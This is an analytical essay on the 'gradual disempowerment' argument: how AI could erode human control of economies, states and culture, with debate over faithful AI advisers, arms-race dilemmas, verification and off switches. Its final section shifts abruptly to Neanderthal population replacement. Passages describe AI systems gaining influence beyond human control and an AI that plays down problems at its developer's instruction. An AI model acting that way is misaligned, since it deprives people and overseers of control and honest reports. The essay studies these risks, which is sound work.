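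Others had made parts of this argument earlier. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which AI pursues what people can easily measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, until those measures no longer track what anyone wants and people can't change course. Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would work like natural selection, favouring AI systems that gain influence rather than those that serve people. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" AI catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on why institutions have served people, and therefore on what might make them stop doing so.

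*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios, identifies an assumption that such accounts share, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. But the first people to lose their jobs would still have votes, and most of the institutions around them would still need human labor. A frightened government might then slow the spread of AI, and the process could stall well before people lost control.

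### Who would own the machines?

Most working people live on their wages. They can also strike, and what they buy decides much of what companies produce. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell explains why the accumulation of machines hasn't undermined workers' position so far. A hammer is of little use without a hand to hold it, so as the rich acquire more machines, each extra machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. In developed countries, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. But if machines could do all the work, they would remain useful however many there were, and the owners' share would rise towards 100%.

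Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their economic influence along with their wages. Davidson thinks this doesn't follow, because if nobody earned wages, all income would go to owners of capital, who are people. Companies might never pay AI systems. If they did, AI systems would compete with endless copies of themselves until their wages only just covered the cost of the computers they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI's earnings at more than 50% and give the money to their citizens. Davidson does expect a small number of people to end up with most of the wealth.

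That number might be small, judging by Trammell's figures. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42% held no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, typically the family home, and a cheap house in Kansas City is of little use in an automated economy. Ordinary investors also can't buy directly into most private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell concludes that without a steep, global tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to those who saved the most among the people richest at the time of the transition and their heirs.

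If he is right, most people would lose their economic influence to other people. This would be power concentration, in which a small group gains control at everyone else's expense, and it is a less extreme outcome than Kulveit and colleagues predict.

Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that even the owners of capital would lose control. He compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, dominated politics and had the money to build factories and railways. Within 100 to 200 years, they were a minor or irrelevant force.

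Millidge gives several reasons. Land stopped being the most valuable thing to own, and owning a lot of it didn't guarantee a share in a steelworks. An aristocrat could in theory have protected himself by buying a little of everything, as index funds do now, but much of the growth came from new firms. Many of these started with a small loan and expanded using their own profits, so they needed little money from investors like him. He couldn't make up the difference through rent either. He knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus, but he had little idea what a factory on the same land would earn.

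Any new value that the original owners fail to capture goes to others, whose holdings then compound. If newcomers take 1% of the original owners' share in each round of investment, the original owners hold less than half of the economy after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they would lose their share much faster than this, because established owners today probably capture less than half of new value and rapid growth would make each round shorter.

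He also doubts that owners control much of what they own. A company's managers know more about it than its shareholders do and care more about any particular decision. AI managers would have even more information and act faster. People might therefore lose practical control while still legally owning everything.

Owners can fall behind other owners just by spending some of their income. Suppose two groups of owners start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One group spends 3 percentage points of that return and reinvests the other 7, while the other group reinvests everything. After 50 years, the spenders are about 29 times as rich as they started (1.07 to the power of 50), and the others about 117 times (1.10 to the power of 50). The spenders live very well, but they own a quarter as much as the other group, and their share of the combined wealth has dropped from a half to a fifth.

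Being 29 times richer helps with most purposes, but less with buying things in fixed supply, such as land, when rival bidders are 117 times richer. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, said he expects the early stages to look very good for the average person, with cheaper and better goods and services. He thinks the danger comes later, after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. By then, an acre that supports a few people might support a great deal of computing.

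Readers who discussed the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, disagreed about how European nobles fared. One pointed out that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that lasted. One of them cited an estimate that eighteenth-century Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people, and doubted that anything like that proportion lives on inherited land now. The rich heirs don't contradict Millidge in any case, because he expects people to become far wealthier than they are today while their share of the economy shrinks, much like a duke who has a large income but no say in government.

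A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the aristocrats lost their position to other humans. For humanity as a whole to lose ownership, AI systems would have to own property themselves or run companies that no person controlled. Millidge assumes that such systems will exist, but writes that companies have little direct economic incentive to build them, and that they are more likely to come from mistakes, malice, or firms giving AI slightly more autonomy each year. Davidson sees no competitive reason for AI to own anything, because a person who lets her AI invest as it likes and keeps the proceeds should do as well as an AI that works for itself.

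Kulveit replied to Davidson that ownership can become a formality. The history of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, dates back to officials who collected customs in about the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the money. The office still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer has that say. Kulveit thinks human shareholders could end up in a similar position. That depends largely on whether the AI systems that run companies do what the owners want, so the economic dispute becomes one about alignment.

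Ownership and taxation also need a state that enforces them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that Trammell's essay relies on property rights surviving while calling for heavy wealth taxes, which Mowshowitz considers the gentlest way of overriding those rights. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, adds that property has not survived changes of this size in the past. A worker who loses her savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or government payments couldn't do that if the money stopped. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting a small rent forever, but he claims they would be very vulnerable if someone decided to stop paying it.

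*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, urges governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. This seems sensible, but it supports much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because if people need the state to protect their economic influence, they have to keep their influence over the state.

### States that don't need their citizens

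Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy owes its success less to moral progress than to competition between countries. States that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies than states that didn't. If AI did the work and the fighting, a government that neglected its citizens would no longer fall behind.

The closest existing comparison is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on its people's work. Its rulers can pay soldiers and officials without bargaining with taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence, and *Position* predicts that a government funded by taxes from AI would behave similarly.

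*Position* wrongly groups Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both Gulf states have used oil money to give their citizens subsidies and public jobs, though Saudi citizens cannot vote out their rulers. The comparison with oil states therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws, namely that people whose government doesn't need their taxes may live comfortably and still have very little collective control.

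Norway has a lot of oil too, and it remains a democracy. It had democratic institutions long before it found the oil, which suggests that income of this kind is less dangerous where people already firmly control their government. That is encouraging for today's democracies but not conclusive, because Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, run its companies and serve in its army, and a fully automated state would not.

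Duvenaud also points to monarchs, who once had absolute power and became figureheads. Again, the history is less gradual than he implies. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after he also tried to govern against Parliament. French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. One of Davidson's readers argues that later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to these three. If so, the decline of monarchy looks more like a takeover followed by concessions than a gradual loss that nobody intended.

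In Duvenaud's account of how citizens would lose influence, politicians first take advice from AI, much as they now rely on human advisers, and for a while they represent voters better. Then people start to fear for their jobs and elect candidates who promise to keep humans in charge. Those candidates find that they can't slow automation without falling behind other countries, so they let it continue. Voters then elect another party, and the same thing happens. This can happen without any single party holding on to power, because each one faces the same pressure.

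Duvenaud expects protest to fail as well. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of spare time, he thinks they could disrupt a country so much that its government would restrict their freedom to prevent the state's collapse. Wiblin pointed out that people would then be losing power just when they had more time and better tools for politics than ever. Duvenaud answered that the government would crack down because protest had become so effective. Governments today also put up with a lot because the economy depends on people travelling, meeting and doing business, and that reason for tolerance would disappear.

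Citizens might also turn against one another. If everyone lived on a basic income (a regular payment from the state) and the total budget were fixed, each group could get more only if another got less. People would then have a reason to argue that their neighbours' way of life deserved less support. Duvenaud grants that they could instead unite to demand a larger total.

Davidson accepts much of this as a risk to ordinary citizens but doesn't see how it would disempower the people at the top. He expects a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a few companies to lead in AI, with perhaps dozens of people in charge of them. If those people had honest and capable AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small could probably agree to hold back. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses control, even though developers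 have solved alignment, is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how states work. In his view, a person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant than its master. If a government's AI systems serve the state as a whole, officials could end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects other parts of the state and many citizens to fight that. Another defender of the argument suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI do as it pleases afterwards. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously the right one.

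These replies help explain how one leader could become a figurehead. They don't explain nearly as well why every leader would, when all of them could watch it happening and most would want to stop it. Davidson therefore seems right that power concentration is the more likely result. For almost everyone except the leaders, the two outcomes would have much in common, since citizens with no influence over their government have lost collective control whether a dozen executives hold power or nobody does. But people might still be able to persuade or overthrow a dozen executives, which would be impossible if no one were in charge.

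### Who makes culture, and for whom?

Culture has depended on people to make it and to be its audience, so beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit. Today, for example, a movement that persuades its members to stop working and cut themselves off from their families soon runs short of money and recruits. If AI made its videos, answered its followers at any hour and earned its income, the movement could keep growing however badly its members fared.

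Davidson thinks this is one of the paper's best points, but he doubts that it would lead to a loss of control. He argues that people would still choose and pay for what they read and watch, even if AI produced most of it. People who chose things that were bad for them would visibly do worse, and others would imitate those who chose well and gained money and status.

Kulveit replied that this treats people's tastes as if they came from outside culture, when culture forms most of them. Whoever produces most of what people see will shape what they want to see next. He added that influence doesn't require wealth, and gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who have very little money but run anonymous social media accounts that affect right-wing debate in America. Davidson responded that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, so they would still control what shaped their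 tastes. That is less reassuring if the owners are companies competing for attention. People already produce clickbait because it pays, without wanting to make their readers worse off.

Another of Davidson's readers compares AI with the writers of eighteenth-century France. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, though he opposed much of what it stood for, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if 99% of the money for AI-made culture went to material that favoured giving power to AI, the remaining 1% might pay for equally entertaining material that didn't, and people could choose between them. The argument assumes that people would come across both kinds and like the second, but it does show that producing most of a culture doesn't guarantee control over it.

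No society has ever had a culture made mostly by something other than people, so there is less evidence about culture than about the economy or the state. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are relevant, but they tested single conversations, and the effects mostly faded. They may be a poor guide to what would happen to someone who grew up surrounded by AI-made stories, friends and news, which would take decades to test.

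### Would one loss lead to another?

People could probably deal with any one of these losses if they kept their influence elsewhere. If they lost their wages but controlled their governments, they could vote for a tax on capital. If their governments stopped listening but still needed their work, they could strike. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these defences would fail together. Rich companies already influence governments, and companies that no longer needed workers could use that influence to oppose the tax. The media people depended on could persuade them to oppose it too.

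Davidson asks whether economies, states and cultures might instead help keep one another working well, since all three work reasonably well today. Voters could tax AI companies while voters still have the power to, and people with money could pay for news and art that served them well.

The best answer is that competition pushes in the same direction in all three areas. A company, army or television channel that delegates more to AI gains on its rivals, while holding back brings no immediate advantage. One defender of the argument thinks the most dangerous link is cultural, because people might come to believe that handing power to AI as fast as possible is good. Companies and governments already doing so would have an incentive to encourage that belief.

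History partly supports Davidson's expectation that people correct such problems. Workers in industrial countries won the vote, shorter hours and state pensions after a period in which factory owners had most of the power. But they won these things while factories and armies needed them. If Duvenaud is right about why governments gave way, the same pressure wouldn't work after AI had replaced the workers. It could still work beforehand, so much depends on whether people act while most of them have jobs. They may not feel much urgency then, because the early effects of delegation would mostly be pleasant.

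### Delegation in 2026

In late 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. In a statement that TheWrap reported, he wrote that AI had nearly solved coding, would probably outperform the best people in almost every field, and could speed up research beyond what humans can understand or monitor. He called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is inevitable and that companies need only work out how to build it safely. He believes AI could instead give everyone more agency, but that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

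Wang's writing about coding supports the premise that AI removes the need for people, but only in part and only for one kind of work. He was describing what AI can do rather than how many programmers employers still want, and his company has an interest in AI seeming powerful. His remark about the default path is better evidence for the premise about competition, because he helps run one of the competitors and seems to think that changing direction would take more than one company.

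Wang also gave some evidence against that premise. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to put safety first, and that its peers had all signed an accord on superintelligence. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called on every AI laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to build AI that improves itself. Companies can evidently hold back to some extent when their leaders are worried. But postponing a product is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up automation for good, and outsiders can't easily check a promise about computing power.

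Wider use of AI doesn't by itself show that firms need fewer people. If more firms adopt AI, or let it write more of their code, that suggests that delegating work to it is profitable, as the premise about competition requires. But AI can also make workers more valuable. The customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied resolved more issues with an AI assistant, which made each of them more valuable to the company. A fall in employment among young workers would be more direct evidence that employers need people less, especially if it were confined to the jobs that AI does best and didn't coincide with a general slump in hiring. If AI came to lead much of the research at the companies that build it, the need for people might fall faster in other occupations too, though outsiders would need to check a company's own estimate of how much research its AI leads.

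Even strong evidence of job losses wouldn't show whether governments had begun to neglect the people who lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing measures of how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics. For the state, one could start with the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and with how often governments change a policy after most voters turn against it. If the wage share fell for years but governments changed unpopular policies at least as often as before, they would still be listening to people whose money they no longer needed, which would cast doubt on the argument's first premise.

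## Would well-behaved AI systems prevent the loss of control?

Well-behaved AI systems would make it less likely that everyone loses control, but they couldn't rule it out. They would need to serve people and not only the institutions that deploy them, and those people would need to ask for advice and act on it. Rivals would also need some way to trust each other's promises. Without that, an honest AI adviser may identify a danger and still have no safe option to recommend.

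### The faithful adviser

Critics in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper argued that well-behaved AI systems would help people avoid losing control. Suppose developers solve alignment cheaply, so that anyone can have a very capable AI that works faithfully for them. Before company directors or government ministers hand over more of their decisions, they can ask their AI systems where this will lead. If the answer is that people will end up with no influence, they will choose something else. Self-interest is reason enough to ask, because shareholders want to keep their money and presidents want to stay in power.

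Like Davidson, the critics accept that a few people might end up with most of the power. They deny only that everyone would lose it. They also don't see delegation as a loss of control in itself, since an owner who lets an AI run her company still has control if she decides what happens to the profits.

Christiano had made a related argument about competition with AI systems that work for no one. An AI that works for a person can gain influence in the same ways as these systems, such as by investing well or lobbying governments. People would be at some disadvantage because they also want to enjoy their wealth. If independent AI systems held 1% of all resources and invested everything, while people held 99% and invested a tenth of it, the AI systems would end up with roughly a tenth of the long-term influence instead of a hundredth. Christiano considers this a one-time loss. That is true if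 people set aside a fixed sum and let it grow, but people who spend part of their returns every year would keep falling behind.

One of the paper's authors doubts that loyal representation would be enough, and compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue for them sincerely, but other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth. The monkeys can't take part in most of the city's economy, so they become a small and fairly powerless constituency. Even those with index funds eventually have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

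The comparison with monkeys in a city assumes that some of the city's residents don't work for any monkey. If every resident did, the monkeys would together own the city, however little they understood of it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether there would be powerful AI systems that don't answer to any person, and giving everyone a faithful adviser doesn't settle that question.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, predicts that people would voluntarily give AI more and more power even if every system were aligned to its developer and user, and that humanity probably wouldn't survive this for long. A coauthor of the paper he discusses made a more modest claim in reply, that faithful personal advisers won't necessarily solve collective action problems, in which everyone ends up worse off when each party does what is best for itself, but said this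 was uncertain.

Even without rivals, an adviser that gives people what they want won't necessarily make them wiser. One participant in the discussion imagined officials early in the COVID pandemic, when rules in the United States obstructed testing. Some might have asked their AI systems how to get the rules changed. Others would have asked how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment, and received excellent advice on that. The AI could urge them to consider changing the rules, but then its developers would have decided which of the officials' wishes counted most. This seems harmless in mild cases, just as a doctor doesn't take control of a patient's life by mentioning a risk he didn't ask about. It is more worrying if the AI has to change what people care about before they will listen.

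The adviser might also be bad at forecasting a gradual loss of human influence. Developers can train AI on tasks where they soon find out whether it succeeded, but nobody finds out for decades whether a reform has weakened people's influence over the state. A system could therefore run a company very well but judge poorly where a thousand such companies are taking the country. The critics answer that if very capable AI can't foresee the problem, people can't either, but that doesn't follow if companies build AI that is better than people at profitable work and worse at these long-term forecasts.

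### Whom the adviser serves

Calling an AI well-behaved can mean at least four things. Suppose a health minister asks an AI system whether her hospitals have come to depend on it too much.

| The AI… | How it responds to the minister |
|---|---|
| obeys its developer | It answers as the company instructed, even if that means playing the problem down |
| serves its user | It tells her the truth and helps her do what she wants about it |
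| serves humanity | It also considers patients and citizens, and may refuse to help her exploit the problem |
| remains correctable | It lets people retrain it or switch it off, but may not volunteer a warning |

The faithful-adviser objection relies on powerful people's self-interest, so it needs AI that serves its user, at least when that user has power, but not AI that serves humanity. Correctability, which researchers usually call corrigibility, would help the minister act on a warning, but it wouldn't make the AI give one. Some researchers use "corrigibility" for something stronger, an AI that works as an extension of its user, like an artificial leg, rather than carrying her like a passenger. One of them thinks that this kind of AI would solve gradual disempowerment. It would meet the objection's requirement, but each user would still have rivals.

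It isn't clear that anyone is building AI that serves its user in this sense. One of the paper's authors thinks that today's systems are not aligned to individual people and that no developer is seriously trying to make them so. Companies build most AI, and companies and governments deploy much of it for their own purposes. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry may protect the ministry's budget and reputation along with its patients. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could amplify the ways institutions already fail people by pursuing the institutions' goals more effectively.

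The same author imagines asking such a system for help. It politely agrees that society is on course for disempowerment and that the government needs massive reform. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and the government's own AI systems are monitoring the conversation, so it offers mental health advice instead. This is a caricature, but it illustrates how a system could warn people without helping them act, while the objection depends on people getting both.

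The critics reply that people who run organisations are too shrewd to hand control to an AI that serves a mission instead of them. This is convincing for a founder who owns most of her company, but less so for a ministry, which no official owns. The law would probably forbid a minister from making the ministry's AI serve her personally, and most citizens would want such a ban.

### Two countries with honest advisers

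One of the paper's authors asks whether several small states could stop an arms race between them if each had its own AI diplomats. To see why they might not, suppose two countries are each deciding whether to let AI command their forces without waiting for human officers. AI responds in seconds, while officers take hours. The table gives invented scores for how well the first country does. The same scores apply to the second country with the roles swapped.

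| | Second country holds back | Second country delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **First country delegates** | 4 | 1 |

Both advisers can predict that the two countries would be better off holding back, with 3 points each, than delegating, with 1 each. But delegating gains either country a point whatever the other does, so each adviser, if it is faithful, will warn its government about where the race is heading and then recommend joining it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both governments can end up with 1 point without being foolish or badly informed.

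A defender of Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a starker version, in which one team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Another team asks for the same thing but requires that people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be the first team, and its people will no longer be in charge.

A critic of this example argues that more than one team might survive and that keeping people in charge might cost almost nothing. The second team's AI could pursue power just as hard as the first team's while leaving people to decide what the power is ultimately for. It would also have to keep them alive, but even if that cost as much as today's entire economy, it would take only 1% of an economy 100 times the size. On this view, the scores in the table are wrong because a country could delegate command of its forces and stay in control.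 The race would then waste a lot of money without disempowering anyone.

The disagreement is about whether keeping control of AI would put people at a one-time disadvantage or a growing one. A country that loses 10% of its power relative to its rivals once still has 90%, while a country that loses 2% of what remains every year has 13% after a century. If alignment is solved, a one-time disadvantage seems more likely, because people who can trust their AI don't need to keep slowing it down.

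Even if today's AI systems were well behaved, people would have to keep trusting new ones. An aligned AI might tell its user that it could build a successor that would beat her rivals but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. A user who expected to lose otherwise might agree. If she and later users accept ten such offers, the chance that every successor was aligned is about 35% (0.9 to the power of 10). Critics could fairly call the result a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment, but people would still have reached it by following an aligned AI's honest advice.

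Caution puts a company at a much greater disadvantage if alignment isn't solved beforehand. A critic who thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely gives a rough example. Two companies race to build powerful AI, and luck gives one of them a lead of up to three months. If one company spends a month on alignment work that has a 50% chance of succeeding, its chance of finishing first drops from a half to a third, and its chance of doing so with an aligned system is only a sixth.

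### Verification, enforcement and shared advisers

The two countries could escape the trap if each could check what the other was doing. Suppose they agree to hold back, and inspectors have some chance, p, of catching a country that secretly delegates before it gains anything. If inspectors catch it, the other country delegates too. A country that cheats gets 4 points if it succeeds and 1 if it is caught, which averages 4 − 3p. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3, so it does better than a cheat if p is above one third.

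Fairly poor inspections would be enough, which is encouraging. But the result depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. If secret delegation won the contest outright and was worth 10 points, inspectors would need to catch more than about 78% of cheats. An agreement is easiest to keep when no single violation would be decisive, which is an argument for making it early.

Rival countries have agreed to verified limits on weapons. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. Verifying that people still make military decisions would be much harder than counting missiles. An inspector could confirm that an officer approves every order, but an officer who approves each of the AI's recommendations within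 two seconds would also pass the inspection.

Within one country, the government can enforce an agreement directly. If the law requires every bank to have people make certain decisions, no bank loses customers to a domestic rival by obeying it. Competition therefore seems to give companies less reason than armies to give up control, unless the companies also compete abroad or have more influence over the law than voters do.

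A third possibility is for both countries to share an adviser. An AI system could read each side's secret military records and report only whether either was breaking the agreement, so neither would have to reveal its secrets to the other. But both would have to be certain that nobody had tampered with the system, and the country with the weaker engineers would have good reason to doubt this. The system would also need to serve the agreement rather than either government, which requires a different kind of alignment from the one the faithful-adviser objection assumes.

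More intelligence might make agreement easier or harder. AI diplomats could draft thousands of possible treaties in an afternoon, find terms that people would have missed and work out what each side stood to lose. But they could also be better at hiding violations. Each side might try to commit itself first, for example by arranging to delegate automatically unless the other side accepted unfavourable terms. If both did this, neither could back down. A country with less capable diplomats might also reject a complicated power-sharing treaty because it couldn't tell whether the treaty would later ruin it.

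The author who proposed the arms-race example considers this the main open question, and nobody has much evidence about it. More intelligence would probably help most when the parties want similar things but can't work out the details. It would help less when they disagree over who gets more or can't check each other's promises. The arms race involves both problems.

The number of people who listen also matters. If only 1% of people took good advice about their investments, those people could keep their share of the economy, and some humans would still have influence. An agreement, however, needs almost all the major parties to take part. If half the governments let their AI systems negotiate a treaty and the other half thought this was silly, the race would continue. The faithful-adviser objection is therefore a much stronger reason to think that some people would remain powerful than that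 people together could change course.

### AI that people can switch off

People could lose collective control even if every AI system had a working off switch. A switch gives people control only if they can accept the consequences of using it. Suppose AI reads 2 million scans a year for a national screening programme, and the country's remaining radiologists could read 200,000. The minister can switch the AI off, and it won't resist. But nine in ten patients would then have nobody to read their scans, so she will switch it off only if the AI is causing even more harm than that. As radiologists retire, switching it off would leave more patients without anyone to read their scans, so she will have to tolerate more harm from the AI.

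Different organizations would also control the off switches for different AI systems. A bank can turn off its own trading software, and an army its own command system, but whichever does so alone falls behind its rivals. A society may therefore be unable to turn off all its AI systems even if it can turn off any one of them.

One sceptic points out that people don't have complete control of this kind now. In a liberal democracy, most citizens might want a particular company to shut down a data centre and fail to make it happen, because the law protects the company. Someone else replied that a large majority who really cared could have a law passed. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a fairer test of lost control is whether a large, determined majority could still do what it could have done before AI. Legal protections also differ from dependence on AI, because a parliament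 can repeal a law in a week but can't train 1,000 radiologists that quickly.

Off switches still have some use. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, the loss would be permanent only if people had no realistic means of regaining their influence. A country that could switch off its AI and endure five terrible years while it trained new staff would still have such a means, though a government facing elections might never use it. Keeping some trained people in practice and rehearsing outages would make those years less terrible, and would probably give the country more control than a better switch would.

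### Would people resist?

So far, the argument has been mostly about leaders and their advisers. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that this leaves out most of society. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, his August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, he objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies sliding towards catastrophe with little opposition, and that all the feedback loops in their scenarios make matters worse.

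Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave out how people interpret what is happening to them. A bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause. People then organise, as when English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects that people who lose their work or autonomy to AI could form a movement against it, and that those whose income depends on AI could form another to defend it.

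He also thinks the scenarios neglect institutions. Early choices can be hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute about the width of railway tracks. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has more control over companies, so people seem unlikely to lose influence in the same way everywhere. Finally, people may become attached to AI companions or resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom.

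He derives the idea of a "social singularity" from these mechanisms. This is a sudden break in how society works, caused by people expecting very powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Riots, bans or a war over AI might happen before AI could do what people feared.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument can supply some of its missing steps. Duvenaud's account of voters who keep electing parties that can't slow automation already includes opposition and explains why it might fail. Jedlička gives him some support by conceding that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, but also notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. But the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues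 expect that kind of dependence to weaken.

Some of the missing steps would even strengthen the defenders' argument, which has to show how a loss of control could become permanent. If early choices are hard to reverse, that explains how. The way people interpret each new delegation could support either side, because they might see it as progress. Violent resistance might also speed up the handover if it frightened governments into relying more on AI for policing.

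The objection that countries differ is harder to answer. The kind of catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe has to be global, or nearly so. A country can fall behind economically and still control its own affairs, as plenty of poor countries with rich neighbors do. The argument's defenders therefore have to show that countries which delegated everything to AI would conquer or coerce the others, or buy up what those countries depended on. This means military competition matters more to their argument than competition between companies, though the latter gets more attention.

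Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong any of these mechanisms would be, so he can't show that opposition would stop the process. He argues that the scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as described, but that is true of almost any forecast. His critique gives more reason to doubt that people would lose control smoothly and everywhere than to expect that they would keep it.

### Measures, limits and new objectives

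Measuring how much influence people and AI each have, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, would help with several of these problems. Advisers could use the measures to make better forecasts, and a treaty could refer to them. Researchers have tried only parts of this. Sharma and colleagues measured something similar for individuals in their study of conversations with Claude, but there seems to be no equivalent for an economy or a government.

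A bad measure could do harm. If voters judged a government by how often its policies matched public opinion, the government could use persuasive AI to change public opinion instead of its policies. Recording what people thought before the government began to campaign would partly address this, but it would not resolve Christiano's older worry that AI will pursue whatever people can measure and neglect what they want.

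Governments and unions have begun to limit AI in important roles, as in the screenwriters' contract and the European Union's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement showed that rivals can agree on a limit, but it included no way to check compliance, and neither country had much to gain from breaking it.

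A country loses least by limiting AI in roles where countries don't compete on speed. Keeping human judges, legislators and election officials would put it at very little disadvantage, and these people could later help it reverse other decisions. Limits on AI in companies and armies would be a greater disadvantage and would probably need international agreement. In every case, people also have to do the job properly. If a judge signs whatever the software drafts, the public loses most of what the limit was supposed to protect.

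Some researchers propose changing what AI systems aim for, so that they preserve people's power to act. A simple measure of that power is the number of outcomes a person could bring about by her own choices. Someone with three separate yes-or-no decisions can reach eight outcomes. If an assistant makes two of the decisions for her, she can reach only two, even if it chooses well. Researchers usually take the base-2 logarithm of this number, which is 3 for eight outcomes and 1 for two. Adding these logarithms across a population favours people with few options, because going from one reachable outcome to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

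Counting options has obvious problems. A choice between eight flavours of ice cream would count for more than a choice between two presidential candidates. People also give up options on purpose, such as when they marry or make a promise, and an assistant that tried to stop them would be annoying or even harmful. One person's power can also reduce another's, so someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

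A less obvious difficulty is whether to measure people's power by what they can do with the AI or without it. A radiologist with good software can diagnose as many patients as ever while her own skill fades. An AI would detect this loss, and have a reason to keep her in practice, only if it measured what she could do without the software. Of the two measures, only this one would protect a country's ability to switch its AI off.

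Researchers have tried objectives of this kind in small simulations and simple games, where they can list every outcome. Nobody knows how to list every outcome for a hospital, let alone a country. Companies also may not want to adopt these objectives, because an assistant that sometimes made users do the work themselves would lose some of them to a competitor that did it for them.

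## Why were some earlier human populations replaced?

Newcomers replaced some earlier human populations by raising more surviving children, arriving in greater numbers or absorbing them through interbreeding, and often by a combination of these. Archaeologists call all of these population replacement, so the term doesn't imply killing. The best-known example is the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Specialists still disagree about why, and some doubt that modern humans needed any advantage. Researchers know more about two later replacements, by Europe's first farmers and by people who moved to Britain after about 2500 BC, because they have DNA from hundreds of skeletons.

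### The Neanderthal record

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for roughly 400,000 years, but there were never many of them. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) cites estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 people. They lived in small groups, some very isolated. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) describes a man who lived in Siberia about 110,000 years ago, whose group was smaller and more isolated than those of later Neanderthals in Europe. Early eastern and later western Neanderthals differed genetically as much as the most distinct human populations do today.

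Modern humans evolved in Africa and had reached northern Europe by about 45,000 years ago. It is uncertain how long they overlapped with Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman estimate 10,000 to 15,000 years across Europe and the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean coast), but *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) mentions estimates as low as 2,600 to 5,400 years. A shorter overlap would make the replacement harder to explain by chance.

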